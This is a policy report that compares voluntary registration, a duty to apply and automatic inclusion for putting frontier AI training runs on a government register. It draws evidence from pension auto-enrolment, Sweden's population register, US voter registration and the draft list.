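# Automatic inclusion or registration by application: how to get frontier AI training runs onto a government register

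## What a registry of training runs is, and three ways onto it

A registry of training runs is a government list of the largest computations companies run to produce artificial intelligence (AI) models, with the name of the company behind each. States keep similar lists of drug makers, chemical suppliers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Officials need to know whom to contact when they trace an accident or enforce a rule. Until recently, as Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), governments learned of a leading AI model when its maker announced it or chose to tell them beforehand.

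Most existing schemes still rely on developers to come forward. Authorities that keep population registers instead enter citizens from records, so nobody has to apply. It is hard to say whether the same method would bring in many more AI developers, because companies, unlike most citizens, may have lawyers and a reason to stay off a register.

### Training runs and compute thresholds

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. A training run is one such computation, or a large further stage of it. The first stage, pre-training, uses a broad mass of text and other data. Later stages, which developers collectively call post-training, teach the model to do things such as hold a conversation or write code.

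Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. The count is a total rather than a speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens it to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 5,300 of these chips ten weeks, and a run of 10^26 would take about 53,000 chips the same time. Chips in real runs work well below their rated speed, so developers need more chips or more time.

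A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a training run, or its developer, falls under a rule. Regulators would rather base the threshold on what a model can do, but nobody can test a model before it is trained. A developer can estimate the compute before the run begins, and an outsider, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. It roughly tracks ability too, because more compute lowers a model's error rate along fairly regular curves, which researchers call scaling laws. Heim and Koessler conclude that a threshold is a good first filter for finding models worth a closer look, but a poor basis for deciding what safety measures each model needs.

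One weakness of the filter for a register is that there is no agreed way to count compute. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning, a common kind of post-training, usually added about 1 percent when they wrote. The EU's AI Act counts everything up to release, including compute used to generate synthetic data. A run near the threshold can fall on either side depending on the method, and developers have put much more compute into post-training since 2024.

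The other weakness is that a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms get the same ability out of less compute. One estimate in *The Role of Compute Thresholds* is that, for language models, these improvements are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That total includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10^26 alone can miss capable models, and said the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*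 (2026).

So a register could hold every run above its threshold and still lack some of the most capable models, because the threshold is badly placed. Automatic inclusion would not move the threshold, but it might change how many of the developers above it get onto the register.

### What the proposals would record

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed a threshold just above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Developers of models above it would have a legal duty to register and to describe, in confidence, each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The company would keep the model itself. A ban on deploying or using unregistered models would give the proposal its force, because customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration.

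*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), also co-written by Hadfield, later set out a much longer design. A model would qualify if it exceeded any one of several thresholds, for example 10^26 operations, 10^14 tokens (fragments of text) of training data, or 10^12 parameters active in use. A model focused on fields such as biological weapons or cyberattack would qualify at 10^23 operations. The entry would give the developer's contact details, the compute, the data and its origin, an outline of the architecture, the hardware, the security measures and the results of any safety tests. Developers would file the entry before releasing the model to the public and confirm or correct it twice a year.

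McKernon and colleagues considered registration during development but deferred it because early entries would be less reliable, many models are never released, and governments would need far more staff. Their register therefore covers only released models and omits any that a developer uses only in-house. Belfield would start earlier, with notice to the government of each planned frontier run. Over time, this might expand to include a risk assessment and then a requirement for approval.

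There is also disagreement about whether each entry on the register should be a developer or a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules should cover large developers rather than particular models. The choice affects how many entries the register would need. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, while Belfield thought that international rules could concentrate on five to ten companies. Missing one company out of ten would also leave a much larger gap than missing one model out of two hundred.

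The EU has enacted a duty to notify the European Commission of models above 10^25 FLOP, and New York has enacted a registration scheme for developers of models above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had required reports to the US government at 10^26 FLOP.

### Three designs

Under voluntary registration, a developer may legally choose whether to register. Under a duty to apply, the law requires the developer to register and sets a penalty for failing to. Under automatic inclusion, the authority registers the developer using records it already holds or receives from others, and the developer need not do anything. A fair version of automatic inclusion gives the developer a right of rebuttal, which is a formal way to argue that it should not be on the register.

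| Design | Who makes the entry | If the developer does nothing | What the authority needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary registration | The developer | No entry, and no offence | A form |
| Duty to apply | The developer | No entry, but an offence | A form, and some way to find those who stay away |
| Automatic inclusion with rebuttal | The authority | An entry | Records that identify the developer |

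The contrast between "opt-in" and "automatic" leaves out the duty to apply, which is the design most laws use. Both Hadfield and colleagues and McKernon and colleagues propose one. As with automatic inclusion, the firm has no lawful choice about whether it belongs on the list, but under a duty to apply it must still act to be listed. A developer that misreads the threshold, miscounts its compute or decides not to apply is missing from the list, as it would be from a voluntary one, until an official notices.

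If a government already requires applications, the useful comparison is between automatic inclusion and an enforced requirement to apply. Suppose a voluntary list includes a third of those who belong on it and an automatic one includes nearly all. Such a government might gain much less than that difference by switching, because its requirement may already have registered most of those a voluntary list would miss.

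Automatic inclusion has a harder requirement in the last column, because the authority must get its data without asking the developer. A tax office can register a worker without asking the worker because the employer has already sent in the payroll. This is third-party reporting, in which someone other than the party concerned must send that party's data to the authority. For training runs, the obvious third party is the compute provider, the company that rents out the chips. If a developer owns its chips, there is no compute provider to report the run, and the authority has to find another source or ask the developer.

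### Coverage and its two errors

Coverage is the share of those who belong on a register who are actually on it, and undercoverage is the share who are missing. Wrongful inclusion is an entry for someone who does not belong, and its rate is conveniently stated as a share of all entries.

If 20 developers in a country have passed the threshold and only 12 of them register under a duty to apply, coverage is 60 percent and undercoverage is 40 percent. There are no wrongful entries, because nobody else registers. If the authority instead builds the list from electricity and chip-rental records, it might include 18 of the 20, along with 4 firms that use many chips for something else. Coverage would rise to 90 percent, but 4 of the 22 entries, about 18 percent, would be wrongful.

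A right of rebuttal would let those 4 firms show that they don't belong on the register, and they have every reason to do so. It would not add the 2 missing developers, since neither has a reason to write in. Rebuttal can also reduce coverage further, because a firm that does belong may win its argument.

The example assumes that someone knows there are 20. In practice the total is the hardest number to get, because a register made of applications does not record anyone who never applied. The research group Epoch AI has tried to count from outside, using company releases, leaderboards and popular downloads. Its list, which runs to about mid-2025, identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more. Epoch believed another 22 were below that threshold but could not confidently rule them out.

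Where a developer had published too little, Epoch AI inferred the compute of language models from test scores. When checked against known cases, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In one of those cases, the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, training took 7.9 × 10^24 operations but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, so an authority that relied on it would have wrongly put the model on a register with a 10^25 threshold. Entering only the 33 would risk leaving out some models that belong, while entering all 55 would, on Epoch AI's own judgment, mean a good number of wrongful entries. This kind of search also can't find models that their developers have kept secret, so true coverage could be lower than either list suggests.

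### Two meanings of "default"

The case for automatic inclusion often relies on the default effect, which is that people are more likely to end up with an outcome if it is what happens when they do nothing. They may put off the form, have no strong view, or take the preset option as a recommendation. Those who object remain free to opt out with a signature.

Lawyers use "default" in a different sense, for a presumption that fixes a party's status until that party proves otherwise. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk, which moves the burden of proof to the firm. The presumption holds because objecting costs money, requires evidence and may fail. Its effect doesn't depend on the firm being busy or forgetful, which a large developer with a compliance department may not be.

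A party that strongly wants to be out will leave under an inertia default, but under a legal default it stays in unless it wins its challenge. Evidence that automatic enrolment works on citizens is therefore weak evidence about AI companies, unless the rule for companies also shifts the burden of proof. Even then, presuming that a model is covered doesn't put it on the register, because the law may still leave it to the developer to report that the model exists.

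### What a developer stands to lose and to gain

McKernon and colleagues write that developers have "meaningful incentives to avoid reporting", including the time it takes and the wish to avoid further regulation. The wish to avoid regulation is probably the stronger incentive. They present their register as a light tool that requires no licence, but they also list what governments could later build on it, including audits, compulsory safety tests and restrictions on access. A company reading that list might reasonably worry less about filling in the first form than about the rules that could follow.

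Where duties already exist, registration changes less than it seems to, because a developer above the threshold owes them whether or not it is registered. Staying off the register only lowers the chance that anyone enforces them. This helps a company less the more visible it already is, and a firm that sells a famous chatbot to millions of people can't hope to go unnoticed.

Where a scheme charges fees, they discourage registration, but they are unlikely to change a laboratory's decision because a frontier training run costs far more. Disclosure is a stronger deterrent because laboratories generally keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. According to IT之家, McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's figures had a competitive downside. A confidential register reduces that downside, but the information could still be leaked or stolen. Publicity can also hurt a laboratory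 if the public sees the register as a list of dangerous products.

Registration can help developers win customers' trust. Hadfield and colleagues point out that company registers give businesses some confidence that an unfamiliar company is not a sham, and McKernon and colleagues would give registered developers a stamp to display. The stamp is worth little unless the law bars buyers from using unregistered models, which is why both proposals include such a rule. Registered developers would also avoid fines, which McKernon and colleagues would set as a share of turnover. Belfield adds a stronger incentive, access to advanced chips, which governments could reserve for developers that submit to oversight.

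Anthropic recommends a lower threshold even though, by McCandlish's account, it would probably bring more Claude models under regulation and might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. This is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would register without a law, because a company can want a rule that also binds its rivals without wanting to be alone on a voluntary list. It is even weaker evidence about developers who have taken no public position. Hadfield and colleagues expected that most of those who comply would mean no harm, and thought a register would help by showing who evades it. But the authority can identify an evader only if it has some other way of knowing that the developer exists.

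## Workplace pensions: defaults for workers, duties for employers

The best-known evidence for automatic inclusion comes from workplace pensions, where employers that enrol staff without asking end up with many more savers than employers that hand out a form. Employers usually have to pay into the pension too. The United Kingdom relies on inertia to keep workers in, but uses letters, deadlines and fines to make employers enrol them. An AI developer facing a register is more like the employer than the worker, since it bears the cost while others get most of the benefit.

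### One company's savings plan

In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a large American health care and insurance company that changed the rules of its 401(k), a US workplace retirement plan that workers pay into from their wages. Until April 1998, employees had to work there for a year before they could join. They then had to fill in a form or phone the plan's administrator, choose how much to pay in and divide the money among about nine funds. From 1 April 1998, anyone could join at once, and the company enrolled each new employee automatically. By default, new employees paid in 3 percent of their wages, all of it to a money market fund, a cautious fund that holds short-term debt. They could decline, or change the contribution or the fund at any time. The company's own contribution stayed the same.

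People are more likely to have joined such plans the longer they have been in a job, so Madrian and Shea compared two groups of employees when each had between 3 and 15 months of service. The plan included 37 percent of those who had joined the company in the year before the change, who had to sign up themselves, and 86 percent of those who had joined in the year after it.

The company had also dropped the one-year wait, which might have explained some of the gap. Madrian and Shea checked this by comparing employees hired a year earlier still, who had waited the full year, with the group that became eligible early but still had to sign up. After 15 to 27 months, participation was 48.7 percent in one group and 49.4 percent in the other, so the wait seems to have made little difference.

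The gap of 49 points is larger than the lasting effect, because many of those who have to sign up eventually do. Before the change, 61 percent of all eligible staff were in the plan. Madrian and Shea therefore put the long-run gain at about 25 points, assuming that participation among automatically enrolled staff stays at 86 percent. The better figure for a register depends on how soon officials need the entry. If they want notice of a training run before the model's release, the 49-point gap is the better guide, because a registration three years later would come too late.

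The default also affected some groups more than others. When employees had to sign up, participation ranged from 13 to 68 percent across pay groups. Under automatic enrolment, it ranged from 80 to 95 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from people who had seldom joined before, mainly the young and the low-paid. Better-paid staff were also quicker to change the settings. Of new employees earning under $20,000, 74 percent were in the plan on exactly the preset terms, compared with 30 percent of those earning between $70,000 and $79,000.

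### The average effect and its spread

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies of defaults with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). According to Columbia Business School's account of the study, this means that about 27 percent more people choose an option when it is the preselected one of two.

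The average is a poor guide to any new case because the studies disagree so much. White et al. (2021) point out in *The Limits of Defaults* that I² in the pooled data was 98 percent, which means that chance explains almost none of the variation in results between studies. Many of the studies found no effect or a negative one. Time to think may partly explain the variation. In White et al.'s experiments, a default helped when people had to decide quickly and made little or no difference when they had longer. A company planning a frontier training run has months, so estimates from hurried choices would probably overstate the effect of a default on it.

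Later work has also lowered the estimated effect on savings. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) tracked what workers in nine 401(k) plans did after they joined. Many changed jobs, often before they were entitled to keep the employer's contributions, and many withdrew their money when they left. The paper estimates that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only 0.6 percent of income. Automatic escalation, which increases a worker's contribution each year unless the worker objects, adds 0.3 percent. Only 40 percent of workers with that default accepted the first increase.

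At firms that adopted both features together, the estimated gap in saving between staff who joined before and after the change fell from 3.5 to 0.8 percent of income once the researchers used actual behaviour, according to the Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time*.

This is consistent with Madrian and Shea, who counted people in the plan but did not estimate their retirement income. Being on the list matters more for a register than for a pension, because officials can use a name and a contact address immediately. But they would also want the safety test results and regular updates that McKernon and colleagues propose. An authority can't get these from electricity bills or chip rentals, so automatic inclusion could produce a complete list of names with little information about each one.

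### Would the same mechanisms work on a company?

Madrian and Shea discuss several reasons why people stay with a default, most of which involve effort, implied advice or a reference point.

They think effort matters most. Choosing a contribution rate and a mix of funds is hard, so people put it off. This fits the slow rise in participation among staff who had to sign up. It also fits the gradual move away from the preset terms among automatically enrolled participants. The share still on those terms fell from 92 percent to 57 percent over 15 months, as people got round to choosing. A large AI developer has staff to file forms, but effort could still keep a smaller one off a register, for instance if it has never heard of the rule. Automatic inclusion would help get such firms onto the register.

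Some employees seem to have read the preset money market fund as the company's recommendation. The best evidence comes from longer-serving staff, who were never enrolled automatically and had to pick their own funds. Those who joined the plan after the company began enrolling new hires automatically were much more likely to choose the money market fund than those who had joined before. A developer's lawyers might take a regulator's list as evidence of how the regulator reads the law, though not as advice on what is good for the developer. If the firm is close to the compute threshold, that evidence could settle a real doubt about whether it has to register. A letter telling the firm to apply would do much the same, so this is hardly an argument for automatic entry.

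The reference point explanation is that people judge a change against what they already have, and feel a loss more than an equal gain. An enrolled worker who opts out gives up a pension, while a worker who never joined has none to give up. Madrian and Shea find some support for this in participation under automatic enrolment, which was higher than even very long-serving workers had reached before. They also cite earlier research on car insurance, where the sums were not trivial. Drivers in New Jersey got a cheaper policy with a limited right to sue unless they asked for the full right, and 20 percent of policies there included the full right. In Pennsylvania, where the full right was the default, 75 percent did.

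Company managers, like other people, may well prefer whatever arrangement is already in place. But a newly listed developer would probably compare its position with last year's, when it was not on the list, or with that of an unlisted rival. Either comparison would make being listed a loss, and the same psychology would push the firm to contest it. That psychology would help the register only if being listed brought something worth keeping, such as the access to advanced chips that Belfield suggests.

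### Clear preferences and the overdraft rule

Even among individual workers, those who know what they want tend to leave a default. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, about 15 percent of new employees opted out, and they did so in their first month. Participation hardly changed after that. Among those who stayed in but changed the preset terms, an unusually large share chose to save 15 percent of pay, the maximum. The default rate was far from the rate they wanted, so they had the most to gain by changing it.

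A default can also fail because someone else works to overturn it. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) argues this from the case of US bank overdrafts. In 2010 the Federal Reserve barred banks from charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and everyday debit-card purchases unless the customer had agreed to the service, so the default was no overdraft and no fee. The fees were valuable to banks, and banks were in regular contact with their customers. Keeping a default usually takes no effort, but Willis writes in a summary of the article that banks made keeping this one more of a burden than giving it up.

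Willis uses this comparison with pensions to identify four conditions under which a default set by policy won't hold: motivated firms oppose it, those firms can reach the consumer, the consumer finds the decision confusing, or the consumer has no settled preference. She concludes that where firms have both the motive and the means to move people out of a default, the default needs substantive regulation alongside it.

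Accounts differ on how badly the overdraft rule turned out. Sarin (2019), in *Making Consumer Finance Work*, tested the rule with data from every bank and zip code in the United States and found that it left consumers better off. This finding is compatible with Willis's account of the banks' tactics, since a rule can help the people who stay with the default even if many others leave. It suggests that a default many people leave may still be better than none.

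Willis's first condition is the important one for a register of AI developers. The problem is worse than it was for overdrafts, because each bank had to persuade its customers one at a time, while a developer free to opt out would only have to make its own decision.

### Duties for British employers

Employers also have a reason to resist automatic enrolment, because it costs them money. The United States long left the decision to them. Madrian and Shea cite a 1999 survey in which 7 percent of firms with a 401(k) used it, though they thought the true share was lower. Congress has since made automatic enrolment compulsory for most plans set up after 2022, and ten states require employers that have no 401(k) to enrol their workers in individual retirement accounts, according to NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving*.

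The UK went further and put the duty on employers in general. Under the Pensions Act 2008, an employer must enrol every worker who is between 22 and state pension age and earns more than £10,000 a year. Workers can opt out within about a month or stop paying in later, but employers cannot opt out of their duty. The Pensions Regulator's *The essential guide to automatic enrolment* (2022) gives the minimum contribution as 8 percent of earnings, including at least 3 percent from the employer.

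An employer therefore saves money whenever a worker opts out, and it sees its workers every day, so it has many chances to encourage them to do so. A similar situation made the overdraft default ineffective. The Pensions Regulator's *Compliance and enforcement strategy for employers subject to automatic enrolment duties* (2016) lists the Act's prohibitions against such pressure. An employer may not induce workers to leave the pension, or suggest to a job applicant that opting out would affect the chances of being hired. Every three years it must also re-enrol eligible workers who opted out and have not joined another scheme.

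With that protection, most workers have stayed enrolled. Participation among eligible employees rose from 55 percent in 2012 to 88 percent in 2020, according to the UK Department for Work and Pensions' *Workplace pension participation and savings trends of eligible employees*. Workplace Journal's *Nine in 10 eligible employees saved into workplace pensions in 2025* (2026) reports that participation reached about 90 percent in 2025 and that between 11 and 12 percent of new savers opted out.

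### Finding the employers

The UK government used tax records to identify employers instead of waiting for them to come forward. Employers deduct income tax from wages through Pay As You Earn (PAYE) and send it to the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC). HMRC passes their details to the Pensions Regulator, the public body that enforces automatic enrolment. The regulator then writes to each employer with the date its duties start. That date is the day the first member of staff begins work, whether or not the letter has arrived. The government phased in the system between October 2012 and February 2018, taking employers roughly in order of the number of people on their largest PAYE scheme.

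The employer must file a declaration of compliance within five months of the start date. According to The Pensions Regulator's *Declaration of compliance checklist*, it must give its PAYE references, the ten-digit code from the regulator's letter and the number of workers it has enrolled. The regulator first called this step registration but changed the name because employers hadn't understood how important the step was, Corporate Adviser reported in 2014.

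The Pensions Regulator's *How we enforce* states that an employer must file a declaration even if it has nobody to enrol. The regulator already has a list of employers that owe it a declaration, so it knows which ones to chase when a declaration doesn't arrive. Without that list, it couldn't tell whether the rule didn't apply to an employer or the employer was ignoring it.

Payroll records include some companies that are not employers and miss some that are. According to Out-Law, many companies turned out to consist of a single director with no staff, and the regulator lowered its estimate of how many employers the rules would cover after hearing from employers and getting access to HMRC's live payroll data. Including these companies by mistake was fairly harmless. HMRC may not require a PAYE scheme for a worker who earns £120 a week or less, so the regulator may never write to that worker's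 employer, even though the employer still has some duties.

### Penalties and compliance

An employer that misses its deadline gets a letter or a compliance notice. If it ignores the notice, it may get a fixed penalty of £400, then a fine that grows daily until it complies. The daily rate is £50 for an employer with up to four staff and rises in steps to £10,000 for one with 500 or more. Wilfully failing to enrol staff and knowingly making a false declaration are crimes, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

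The daily fines are high compared with what an employer could save by not enrolling its staff. Suppose every worker earns £25,000 and the employer owes contributions of 3 percent of full salary. An employer of 500 would save £375,000 a year, and its fines would reach that sum in 38 days. An employer of four would save £3,000 a year, and its fines would reach that sum in 60 days. The regulator can also order the employer to pay the missing contributions. The same fines would not deter a frontier AI developer, since £10,000 a day comes to £3.65 million a year, so a register that copied the method would need higher rates.

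Most employers that receive a first notice seem to act on it. In the year to March 2026 the regulator issued about 80,600 first notices, 33,362 fixed penalties and 12,678 escalating penalties, according to The Pensions Regulator's *Compliance and enforcement bulletin April 2025 to March 2026*. Employers can ask for a review, and the regulator revoked or changed its decision in 4,243 of the 5,715 reviews completed that year. The bulletin gives no reasons, but some of these employers may have complied late, and others may never have owed anything. Either way, an authority that sends notices from its own records should expect to make many corrections afterwards. Very few disputes went further, and the regulator won 221 of the 222 defended tribunal cases that reached an outcome.

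As a result, compliance is very high. On 3 March 2026, 97.8 percent of employers were "ultimately compliant", up from 97.1 percent a year before, according to The Pensions Regulator's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026). This includes employers that acted only after a notice or a fine. By July 2014, 99 percent of the largest employers had met their duties without the regulator using its legal powers, according to CIPP's *Automatic enrolment* (2014). The largest employers are the closest match to big AI companies in visibility and legal staff, but many employers already ran pensions, so the new duty may have changed little for some of them.

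So a duty to apply, backed by a list from another body's records, brought in nearly all the firms on that list without relying on inertia. This weakens the case for automatic inclusion itself, because a government with records good enough to enter AI developers automatically could instead use them to write to developers and demand applications, and might do about as well. Such records may be harder to get for developers than for employers, because a business that pays regular wages normally has to deal with HMRC anyway.

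Independent evidence suggests that compliance is a little lower than the official rate implies. *Enrol up!* (Slaughter 2020), a briefing for the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, used the 2019 Annual Survey of Hours and Earnings to estimate how many eligible employees had not been enrolled in a workplace pension. After allowing for those who had opted out, it found that employers had apparently not enrolled about 3 percent of eligible employees and more than a tenth of eligible agency workers. Of the workers who were enrolled, 1.6 to 1.7 percent were getting less than the minimum contribution from their employer. The survey samples from PAYE records, so it misses people paid off the books, as does the official rate.

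According to figures Slaughter obtained from the regulator, 58 percent of first enforcement actions in 2018-19 followed a missing declaration. Another 41 percent followed unpaid or underpaid contributions, which pension providers, as third parties, must report after 90 days. Whistleblowers accounted for 0.5 percent.

This system is good at catching employers that file no declaration, but weaker against those that declare compliance and don't comply. In hospitality, where many employers failed to enrol staff, the regulator sent more than 300 compliance notices for every 10,000 businesses. In agriculture, which had the fifth-highest rate of non-enrolment of any industry, it sent only 16 per 10,000. The regulator sends these notices when a declaration is missing, so farm employers were probably declaring compliance while leaving some workers out. The regulator had access to payroll data that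 might have exposed some of them, but analysis of that data led to only 0.6 percent of its first enforcement actions.

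## Population registers, voter rolls and the draft list

The Pensions Regulator used payroll records to find employers, but each employer still had to file its own declaration. Some governments go further and enter people on a register themselves, as the Nordic countries do for nearly every child born there. The United States has no population register, so citizens have traditionally applied to join the voter roll, and young men have had to sign up for the list the government would use in a military draft. Many US states now add voters from driving-licence records, and Congress has ordered a similar change to the draft list from December 2026.

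### How people get onto the Swedish register

The Swedish Tax Agency keeps Sweden's population register. After a birth, the hospital or midwife notifies the agency, which enters the child and issues a personal identity number. The parents then have three months to register a name, but the child is on the register even if they don't. This third-party reporting works well because a midwife has no reason to hide a birth, and the agency can use the parents' own entries to check whether the child belongs on the register.

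Even Sweden's population register, the standard example of automatic inclusion, requires people who move to the country to apply. Anyone who expects to stay for at least a year must notify the Tax Agency, prove their identity and, in most cases, show a right to live in Sweden. People who move within the country must report their new address within a week. Other authorities must tell the agency when they suspect an address is wrong, and landlords must say who rents a flat if the agency asks.

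Immigrants have strong reasons to apply. Banks, employers and clinics ask for the identity number, and without one it is hard to get the electronic ID that Swedes use for payments and public services. Registered residents can also claim benefits such as child allowance. Election officials draw up the electoral roll from the register, so Swedish citizens living in the country don't have to apply to vote. A resident who left the register would risk losing most of these advantages.

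Ludvigsson and colleagues (2016), in *Registers of the Swedish total population and their use in medical research*, reported that virtually all births and deaths reach the register within 30 days, as do 95 percent of immigrations and 91 percent of emigrations. The 5 percent gap for immigrants measures delay and can't include people who never report their arrival, so permanent undercoverage is harder to measure. People living in Sweden without permission are also missing, although by law they don't belong on the register.

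By the same account, wrongful inclusion, which statisticians call overcoverage, is as much as 0.5 percent of the population, or about 50,000 people in a country of ten million. Most of these people have moved abroad without telling the agency. They gain little by reporting their departure and may lose benefits if they do.

A register of AI developers would probably have the opposite problem, because being listed would bring developers duties and few benefits. A developer that had stopped training large models would ask to be removed, while one that had just started might not report it. Sweden's high coverage of adults depends on how useful the personal identity number is to them, and its coverage of newborns depends on midwives reporting births. There may be no equivalent of the midwife's report for a training run.

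### Asking at the counter or enrolling first

The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 required most US states to offer voter registration to people applying for a driving licence, an arrangement known as "motor voter". Citizens still had to accept the offer. *Does motor voter work?* compared registration across states over time and estimated that such programmes eventually raised it by about 13 percentage points. The effect built up slowly because drivers renew their licences only every few years, so some could not register this way until several elections later.

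Under automatic voter registration, eligible citizens go onto the roll unless they refuse. Oregon started the first such programme in January 2016. When residents who have shown proof of citizenship get or renew a licence, the motor vehicle agency sends their details to election officials, who post them a card. They have three weeks to return it if they want to refuse or choose a party, and those who don't return it are registered.

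Griffin and colleagues (2017), in *Who Votes With Automatic Voter Registration?*, counted more than 272,000 people whom Oregon had added in this way by the 2016 election. They estimated that about 116,000 of them would probably not have registered otherwise. The net gain was therefore less than half the number of automatic entries, because many of the people added would probably have registered anyway. Madrian and Shea's long-run estimate for pensions was about half their first-year gap for the same reason.

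The average effect across states seems small. McGhee and Romero found that automatic registration raised registration rates by 2.1 percentage points, with a stronger effect for Latinos and young people, according to Data for Progress' *Automatic Voter Registration Boosts Turnout Among Young and Low Income People*. This early estimate may understate what a mature programme achieves. Only three programmes were in place by the 2016 general election and another nine by the 2018 one, according to the California Civic Engagement Project, so many drivers had not yet renewed a licence under the new rules. *The Registration and Turnout Effects of Automatic Voter Registration* (McGhee, Hill and Romero, 2021) reported that studies of early-adopting states had generally found some effect on registration and turnout, but that there had been no comprehensive causal analysis.

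Even so, it is far below the 49-point gap that Madrian and Shea found for pensions, partly because automatic voter registration starts from a roll that already includes most eligible citizens. Automatic registration adds only people who deal with a participating agency and give it the necessary information. A government that already requires AI developers to apply would be in a similar position.

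States also differ in when people can refuse. In California and several other states, customers can decline on the form or screen at the motor vehicle office. Oregon and Colorado enrol people first and let them refuse by post. A customer in a hurry may decline at the counter, perhaps because they wrongly believe they are already registered, while someone who throws away the card Oregon mails them stays on the roll. Enrolling first should therefore raise coverage more, but the average of 2.1 points doesn't show by how much. *Voter Registration* (2023), a review of research, calls for more work on how to turn contact with an agency into a registration.

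Enrolling people first also makes mistakes more likely to reach the roll, because they do not confirm their entries. In 2024 Oregon officials found that the motor vehicle agency had sent election officials the details of more than 1,200 people who had not shown proof of citizenship. In many cases clerks had recorded a foreign passport as an American one. A non-citizen enrolled by mistake may face prosecution or deportation for voting.

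Keeping entries up to date also matters. *Automatic Voter Reregistration as a Housewarming Gift* (Kim, 2022) found in a natural experiment that automatically re-registering voters who had moved raised their turnout by 5.8 percentage points. These voters had already registered once, so the gain came from saving them a second application.

### The draft list

The draft list is a better comparison for developers, because registration itself brings a man little benefit and could one day lead to a call-up. Nearly all men living in the United States must register with the Selective Service System, the agency that would run a draft, within 30 days of turning 18. The government has drafted nobody since 1973. Knowingly failing to register is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

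A duty to apply worked well at first. President Carter brought back registration in 1980, and 87 percent of the men required to register did so at post offices within the two-week registration period, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Selective Service System and Draft Registration*. By the fourth month the figure was 95 percent. By January 1986 the government had indicted 20 men for refusing to register and convicted 14, and it has brought no case since. *Fade-Out in Draft Registration* (Mehuron, 2000) reports that compliance fell from 93 percent in 1990 to 83 percent in 2000.

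Congress and the states also linked draft registration to benefits and documents young men wanted. From 1983, young men had to register to get federal student aid, and other laws extended the requirement to job training and federal employment. By 2021, 41 states, four territories and the District of Columbia had laws under which a man registers for the draft when he gets a driving licence or similar identification.

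Not all of these laws are defaults in the sense used for pensions. In Hawaii, a man who refused to register could not have a licence or learner's permit, according to the Star-Bulletin's *Failure to sign* (2008). He could stay off the list only by giving up driving, a much greater burden than returning a card.

The Congressional Research Service (2017) reported that compliance with draft registration had risen to as much as 95 percent by 2015, and that the Selective Service System credited automatic electronic registration under state laws. Hawaii's record fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Kakesako (2000) reported in *Draft compliance rate worst in U.S.* that only 73 percent of Hawaii's men reaching 18 registered in 1999, the lowest rate of any state. Hawaii's licence law took effect in 2002, and by 2008 the Star-Bulletin put compliance at 90 percent by the time men turned 26. Part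 of the increase may come from counting older men, who have had more time to register.

Comparisons between states also suggest that licence laws raise registration. Pennsylvania, which had no such law in 2019, has more people than Ohio, which had one. Yet at the end of 2025 Pennsylvania had 436,700 registered men aged 18 to 25 and Ohio had 580,443, according to the Selective Service System's *Annual Report to the Congress of the United States* (2026). But a law alone doesn't guarantee a full list. Maryland also had one, but only 149,619 men were registered there, compared with 261,918 in Alabama, which has fewer people.

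National coverage has since fallen, from 92 percent in 2019 to 84 percent in 2023, 81 percent in 2024 and 78.7 percent in 2025. The Selective Service System's *Annual Report to the Congress of the United States* (2024) attributes the decline in 2023 largely to a law that ended the student-aid condition and removed the option to register on the aid application form. That form had historically produced about 20 percent of registrations.

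The total number of registrations fits this account. Licence laws produced just over a million registrations in fiscal year 2020, or 44 percent of the total, and 1.17 million in 2023, or 62 percent. These figures imply that total registrations fell from about 2.3 million to 1.9 million a year, even though the licence route grew. The loss of the form can't explain the whole decline, because coverage was already down to about 84 percent in 2022 and the option to register on the form was due to last until October 2023. The end of the aid condition may have had an effect earlier, because the law allowed the Education Department to drop the condition before the deadline.

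Many men also register late, which the figures for all men under 26 do not show. The rate among 18-year-olds fell from 61.8 percent in 2020 to 39.9 percent, according to agency documents quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *US military draft sign-ups plunge in 2 years*. It rose to 42 percent in 2024, according to the Selective Service System's *Annual Report to the Congress of the United States* (2025). Responsible Statecraft points out that some men wait until they are nearly 26, which reduces their exposure to a draft but keeps them eligible for government jobs. Similarly, a developer could wait to register until a customer or regulator asked for proof, long after the training run had ended.

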